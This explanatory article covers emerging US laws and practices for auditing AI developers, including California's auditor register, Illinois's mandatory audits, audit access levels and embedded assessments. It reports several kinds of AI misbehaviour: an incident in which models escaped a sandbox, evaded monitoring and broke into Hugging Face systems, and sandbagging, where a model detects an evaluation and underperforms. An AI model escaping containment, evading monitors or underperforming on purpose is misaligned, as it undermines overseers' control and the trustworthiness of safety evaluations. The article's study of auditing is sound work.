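On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require anyone to hire one. Two months earlier, Illinois had required yearly outside audits of major AI developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The first law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Such an audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors must describe their methods, list their certifications and keep their records for ten years. The people assigned to an audit must together have the skills and any specialised expertise it requires.

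The law's rules on independence are fairly detailed:

- An auditor may not have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay from the client doesn't count as one.
- It may not evaluate its own work.
- It may not assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client and had a significant role in what the audit covers.
- Nobody may seek or discuss a job with the client while working on the audit.

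Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law doesn't, so an auditor can start job talks with a client days after signing a favourable report.

Licensed accountants automatically satisfy the rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards are long established and cover both subjects, so accountants still have to meet real requirements. But accountants wrote them mainly for other kinds of work, and the accounting firms that audited large platforms in Europe tested algorithms very little in the first year.

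The second law concerns "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to write the criteria for recognising them by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider their technical expertise, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free of the client's control. The auditors may accept payment from the client at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Every year they must report on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding. The agency must also write procedures for suspending auditors that have serious conflicts of interest or mislead it.

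The California Assembly analysed an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, which would have created a commission to publish two levels of standards for assessing AI systems, one for legal compliance and one for safety well beyond what the law requires. Under the final law, the existing agency is instead to convene working groups, which must include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts.

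Virginia's HB 797 places no duties on auditors. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether the state should create a framework for auditors. If the commission recommends one, it must also consider whether licensing is feasible. Its report was due by 1 November 2026, and the state budgeted $25,000 for the work. The Transparency Coalition, which testified for California's bills, expects a licensing bill in Virginia in early 2027 if the law works as intended.

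The table compares California's laws with both versions of the Gujarat system.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | AB 1405 | SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | The researchers, at random | The company | The company |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | Usually the company | Usually the company |
| Can pay depend on the result? | It could in practice | Only on accuracy | Not expressly banned, but probably a forbidden interest | No |
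| What qualifications are required? | Degrees and certification | The same | Registration and the necessary skills | Criteria due by 2028 |
| Who repeats the auditor's work? | Nobody, routinely | Engineering colleges, for a random 20% | Nobody, routinely | Nobody, routinely |

California's system looks much more like Gujarat's old rules than its new ones. It is weaker than the old rules in one respect, because it doesn't limit how many years in a row an auditor can work for the same client. It is better than them on job moves and payment by result, and AB 1405 protects an auditor's employees who report misconduct. These comparisons don't predict how California's audits will turn out, because its auditors may have more to fear from lawsuits than Gujarat's did, and nobody has yet worked under these laws.

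AB 1405 relies on complaints. After someone reports misconduct, the agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. But a client who received a lenient audit has no reason to complain, and the law requires the auditor to give the report only to that client. New York's experience suggests that few outsiders will complain about an audit they haven't seen.

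In September 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* set out eight factors that effective outside assessment needs. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. California faces the first two dangers because AB 1405 defines a covered audit by internal controls and legal compliance. Such an audit could miss the harm to immigrants at the bank described earlier.

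The third danger comes from a clause in SB 813 on lawsuits over harm from AI systems. Under the clause, an auditor's examination of the system under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge who doesn't ask what the auditor tested could treat the audit as evidence that the company had behaved responsibly, as many judges have done with anti-discrimination policies.

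The state agency can still fix some of this before the register opens in 2029. AB 1405 lets it adopt further standards on auditors' independence and competence, so it could restore the 12-month ban on joining a client and limit how long the same people can audit one company. It could also try to require auditors to submit their data and code, and have someone repeat a random sample of the tests. Assigning auditors or paying them from a common pool would probably need a new law.

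## Can audits of the most capable AI developers be more than a checklist?

Even a competent, independent auditor would find it harder to audit the developer of an advanced AI model than a factory or a hiring tool. New York could define one ratio for hiring tools because they do one job. But people use general-purpose models to write software, answer medical questions and find comfort when they are in distress, and no single figure covers all of those uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* sorts the risks into deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

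The worst of these harms are rare, so an auditor can't wait to count them, and by the rule of three even thousands of clean trials are far from ruling out a rare disaster. Developers also have some good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how criminals might misuse a model could help them do it. Without those details, outsiders can't recalculate the results as they could with a published impact ratio.

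Some of the danger also arises before a product exists. During internal testing at OpenAI in July 2026, models escaped from a sandbox (an isolated test environment), evaded monitoring and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this among several recent incidents that exposed weak internal safeguards. An auditor who tested only finished products would probably have missed those weaknesses.

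Finally, developers change their systems constantly. Relaxing a filter or connecting a new tool can alter what a model does, so a finding about its behavior can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer releases a new model every two months, a yearly test of one model leaves five untested. Management habits change more slowly, so a finding about how the company decides to release its models should last longer. Auditors of these companies therefore need documents and interviews as well as tests.

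### What an auditor can see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access from three other kinds:

- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
- White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights, and lets the auditor retrain it.
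- Outside-the-box access covers how the developer built and uses the model, including code, training data and internal test results.

Black-box access limits what an auditor can conclude, mainly because nobody can try every input. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains one particular three-word sequence from a vocabulary of 50,000 words. There are 125 trillion such sequences, so testing a million a second would take about four years. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, so the search involves less guesswork.

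An auditor with black-box access also can't tell which part of a product makes it safe. A chatbot might refuse a dangerous request because the model itself declines or because a separate filter blocks the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model, since the thief could run it without the filter. Briefly retraining a model can show whether it still has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally display.

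*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access and treats it as the minimum for an informative audit. Such tests provide concrete evidence about the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box tests are insufficient, not useless. But the paper also holds that black-box results are sure to match a system's behaviour in practice, which is doubtful if a model can recognise a test.

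### What outside assessors do today

When Casper and colleagues wrote, the known voluntary audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. By December 2025 this had changed only a little. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, a few assessors had early or privileged access, and government institutes had begun to see internal documents and models' written reasoning, but most assessors had no more access than an ordinary user. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that assessors typically get too little technical information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice.

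Developers and assessors usually work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. The developer can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what gets published. Some developers' reports mention outside assessors without naming them, so readers can't ask the assessors what they tested.

In these assessments, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have nevertheless found safety issues that developers fixed before release. CAISI's newer agreements with developers also let it assess models after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But the public can't always learn what government testing involves. In August 2026, the White House said it had no plans to publish its framework for vetting models before release (Forlini,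 2026). Only the companies that may take part in the voluntary process would know the details.

The biggest change in 2026 was that developers gave outside assessors roughly the access of an employee who does similar work, which Charnock and colleagues call an "embedded assessment". In March, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and thought an outsider unfamiliar with the company's infrastructure would have struggled to notice one of them. This was a substantive test because it could have come out badly and it found real problems.

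METR and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They asked for more complete records of what the agents had done, but they couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The volume of material forced them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host more embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but the assessor would control the text and state whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

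They also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before the assessor publishes anything. That would undo much of the benefit, because developers could withdraw from assessments that were going badly, and the published ones would then look better than the rest. New York's published hiring audits may also look better than the unpublished ones for this reason.

Continuous access may also make assessors lenient, since they would work beside the same engineers for years. Factory inspectors who had visited a site before reported fewer violations. Rotating the individual assessors would reduce this risk, but few organisations can do the work, and every newcomer would have to learn the developer's systems.

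### The four AI Assurance Levels

An outside reader needs to know how much an assessor saw and how much the assessor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe this.

| Level | Time and evidence | What the auditor still assumes | An example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months. Black-box tests of several versions, with safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says is true | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack |
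| 2. Moderate | Months. Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions, interviews | The samples are typical, and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | The company's own tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release rules |
| 3. High | Years. White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
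| 4. Very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident records, inspection of computer chips, unannounced visits | Nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to evade them |

In January 2026 the paper judged that only Level 1 was achievable. It expected Level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year and, if serious investment began soon, Level 3 possibly in early 2027 and Level 4 possibly in late 2027. It recommends Level 1 for all frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic doesn't fit the scale neatly, because it combined deep access with the short duration and narrow scope of Level 1.

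The paper estimates that Level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, Level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but these figures are very uncertain. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and would gain business if developers bought more audits.

The main reason to go beyond Level 1 is that an auditor can be right about one system and still give a misleading picture of the company. The paper describes four ways this can happen:

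- The auditor examines the main public product, while a riskier model runs inside the company or at a special customer.
- The company changes a setting after the audit, or the version in use was never the one the auditor tested.
- Each part is safe by itself, but the parts are dangerous together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat runs as an agent with powerful tools.
- The public service is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a poorly protected research server.

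A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, but it doesn't mean the company is safer. A Level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer follows a very weak rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against, but its levels don't supply them.

### When the test itself misleads

Most of these levels depend partly on tests of models, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. If it detects signs of an evaluation, it might act more cautiously or perform worse than it can. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call "sandbagging", makes a dangerous ability look weaker than it is. More trials of the same kind don't help, because the model may underperform in all of them.

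Published tests also become less reliable over time, because their questions end up in training data. Suppose a test contains 1,000 dangerous requests that a model should refuse, and the model saw 300 of them in training. If it refuses 99 per cent of those 300 and 80 per cent of the other 700, it scores about 86 per cent overall, which overstates how often it refuses requests it has not seen.

| | Requests | Refused | Share |
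|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 300 | 297 | 99% |
| New to the model | 700 | 560 | 80% |
| Reported result | 1,000 | 857 | 86% |

The model answers 20 per cent of new dangerous requests, but the reported rate is 14 per cent. In a test of dangerous abilities, the same problem would make a model look more capable than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. Casper and colleagues point out that developers who know the questions can also improve a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

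A test may also measure the wrong thing. A model that answers exam questions on computer security may be unable to break into a defended network, and one that fails the exam may still help an expert who can correct its mistakes.

Auditors can reduce these problems by writing private tests and running them where the developer can't watch. They can also examine the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging and compare its behaviour in tests with records of its real work. A black-box auditor can do little of this, which is a strong argument for deeper access. But other researchers can't check private test questions, so readers have to trust the auditor's judgement of what a good result means.

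### Compliance, adequacy and behaviour

Most leading developers publish a safety framework that describes the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model on a set of hacking tasks and to add safeguards if a model completes more than 60 per cent. An auditor could check compliance by asking whether the developer ran the test and added the safeguards when it should have. The auditor could also assess the framework's adequacy by asking whether 60 per cent is a sensible threshold, or test the finished system's behaviour by attacking it to see whether the safeguards hold.

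A developer could pass on compliance and fail badly on the rest, much as Google did in its privacy assessment.

Outsiders can judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate if they bring their own criteria. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does this by scoring developers' frameworks. It gave one framework 90 per cent for promising to share test results with the right people but only 50 per cent on replication, because the framework didn't require third parties to repeat the tests. These scores help readers compare developers' promises, but they can't show whether a developer keeps its promises.

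### What Illinois requires

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of the most capable AI developers. The audits begin on 1 January 2028. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for these developers, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the yearly audit goes significantly further.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies the duty to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally.

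The framework has to cover only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if its chatbot encouraged self-harm among thousands of users in separate incidents.

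The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties under this part of the law, which include following its own framework. This goes beyond checking documents, because a developer that wrote an excellent framework and ignored it should fail. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the responsible senior staff real authority. Many of the equal-opportunity offices that US employers set up after the civil rights laws lacked such authority.

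Adequacy receives much less attention. The law sets no level of acceptable risk and requires the developer only to describe how it "approaches" each subject, including the use of third parties to assess risks. In their current frameworks, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Wording like this would probably satisfy the law. A developer that expected to break its own rule could also weaken the rule first, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

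It is unclear how far the audit will test a model's behaviour. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, but the law doesn't expressly mention access to a model. An auditor could argue that only a test can confirm a developer's claim that a safeguard works, and the developer might reply that its own test records are enough. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but standards for frontier AI are still at an early stage and offer little help in settling this dispute.

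Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, and must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. The state receives the same redacted version. Unlike in Charnock and colleagues' proposal, the auditor doesn't have to state whether the missing passages matter.

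A bad audit result can have legal consequences, unlike under New York's hiring law, because failing to follow the framework is itself a violation. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, those maximums are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of yearly revenue, whereas the European Union can fine a large platform up to 6 per cent. The maximum fine for skipping an audit once is about the estimated cost of a Level 2 audit. Developers may therefore worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

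### The White House accord and a bill in Congress

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use.
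2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

This design is sensible on paper. It covers models during training as well as in use, and it tests whether controls work, not just whether they exist. In the fourth layer, the auditor's findings also go to people with authority over the company.

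But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms the same way. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, says the accord also doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality.

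Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore choose their auditors before settling the standards. If the companies also write those standards, they will decide both who audits them and what counts as a pass.

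Congress could give the federal government a larger role. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill drafted in July, would provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full title includes "Independent Evaluation". If such a law let the government block a release after a bad test result, testing would have an immediate consequence that neither Illinois nor the accord provides.

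The table compares the kinds of assessment that already exist or have a start date.

| | Compliance with the developer's framework | Adequacy of the framework | Behaviour of the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Yes | Not directly | Only if the auditor needs it to check compliance |
| White House accord | Probably, where the framework sets the controls | Unclear until the standards exist | Possibly, if the auditor tests the controls |
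| CAISI testing | No | No | Yes, before and after release |
| METR at Anthropic | Not its main purpose | No | Yes, for part of the monitoring |
| Scores for published frameworks | No | Yes | No |

No row has a clear "yes" in every column. An Illinois auditor could come closest by using CAISI's results and published criticism of the framework as evidence, but the law doesn't require this.

If a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires substantially equivalent audits and incident reports, developers can follow it instead of the Illinois rules. The voluntary accord would probably not meet that condition.

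### Who should decide what an audit covers?

The industry's best argument for flexibility is that nobody yet knows how to audit these systems well. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers hiring outsiders for expertise they lack. Such a developer might need biologists for one model and network security specialists for the next, and a fixed legal checklist could leave both answering outdated questions. Published tests become less useful over time, so auditors must be free to replace them. A rigid rule would also waste the time of the few people qualified to do the work.

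Critics reply that the developer usually holds this flexibility, because it decides whom to invite, what to show them and often whether anyone publishes the result. A developer could hire an excellent team to study a harmless product and truthfully announce an independent assessment. Companies have also tried to limit what auditors see. Google claimed while lobbying the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" for verifying a system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated.

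Both sides have a point, because auditors are the ones who need flexibility. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors choose their own methods and measures and widen the scope when they find something worrying. The law or a standard could fix the rest, including which risks every audit must cover, the minimum access the developer must give and what the auditor must publish. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor could count the refusal against it, as financial auditors already do.

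Developers have reasonable objections to deeper access. Assessors may overhear trade secrets or take them to a competitor, and setting up secure offices takes engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can limit what assessors see and take away, give them monitored devices, and require them to wait before joining a rival. Banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors on similar terms.

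The legal risk is harder to remove. A US court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an assessor's findings could end up in court too. While embedded assessments remain voluntary, developers that admit assessors take a risk that more secretive rivals avoid. A legal duty on every large developer would remove that disadvantage. But if the duty covers only compliance with the developer's own framework, as in Illinois, developers that allow deeper tests will still be at a disadvantage.
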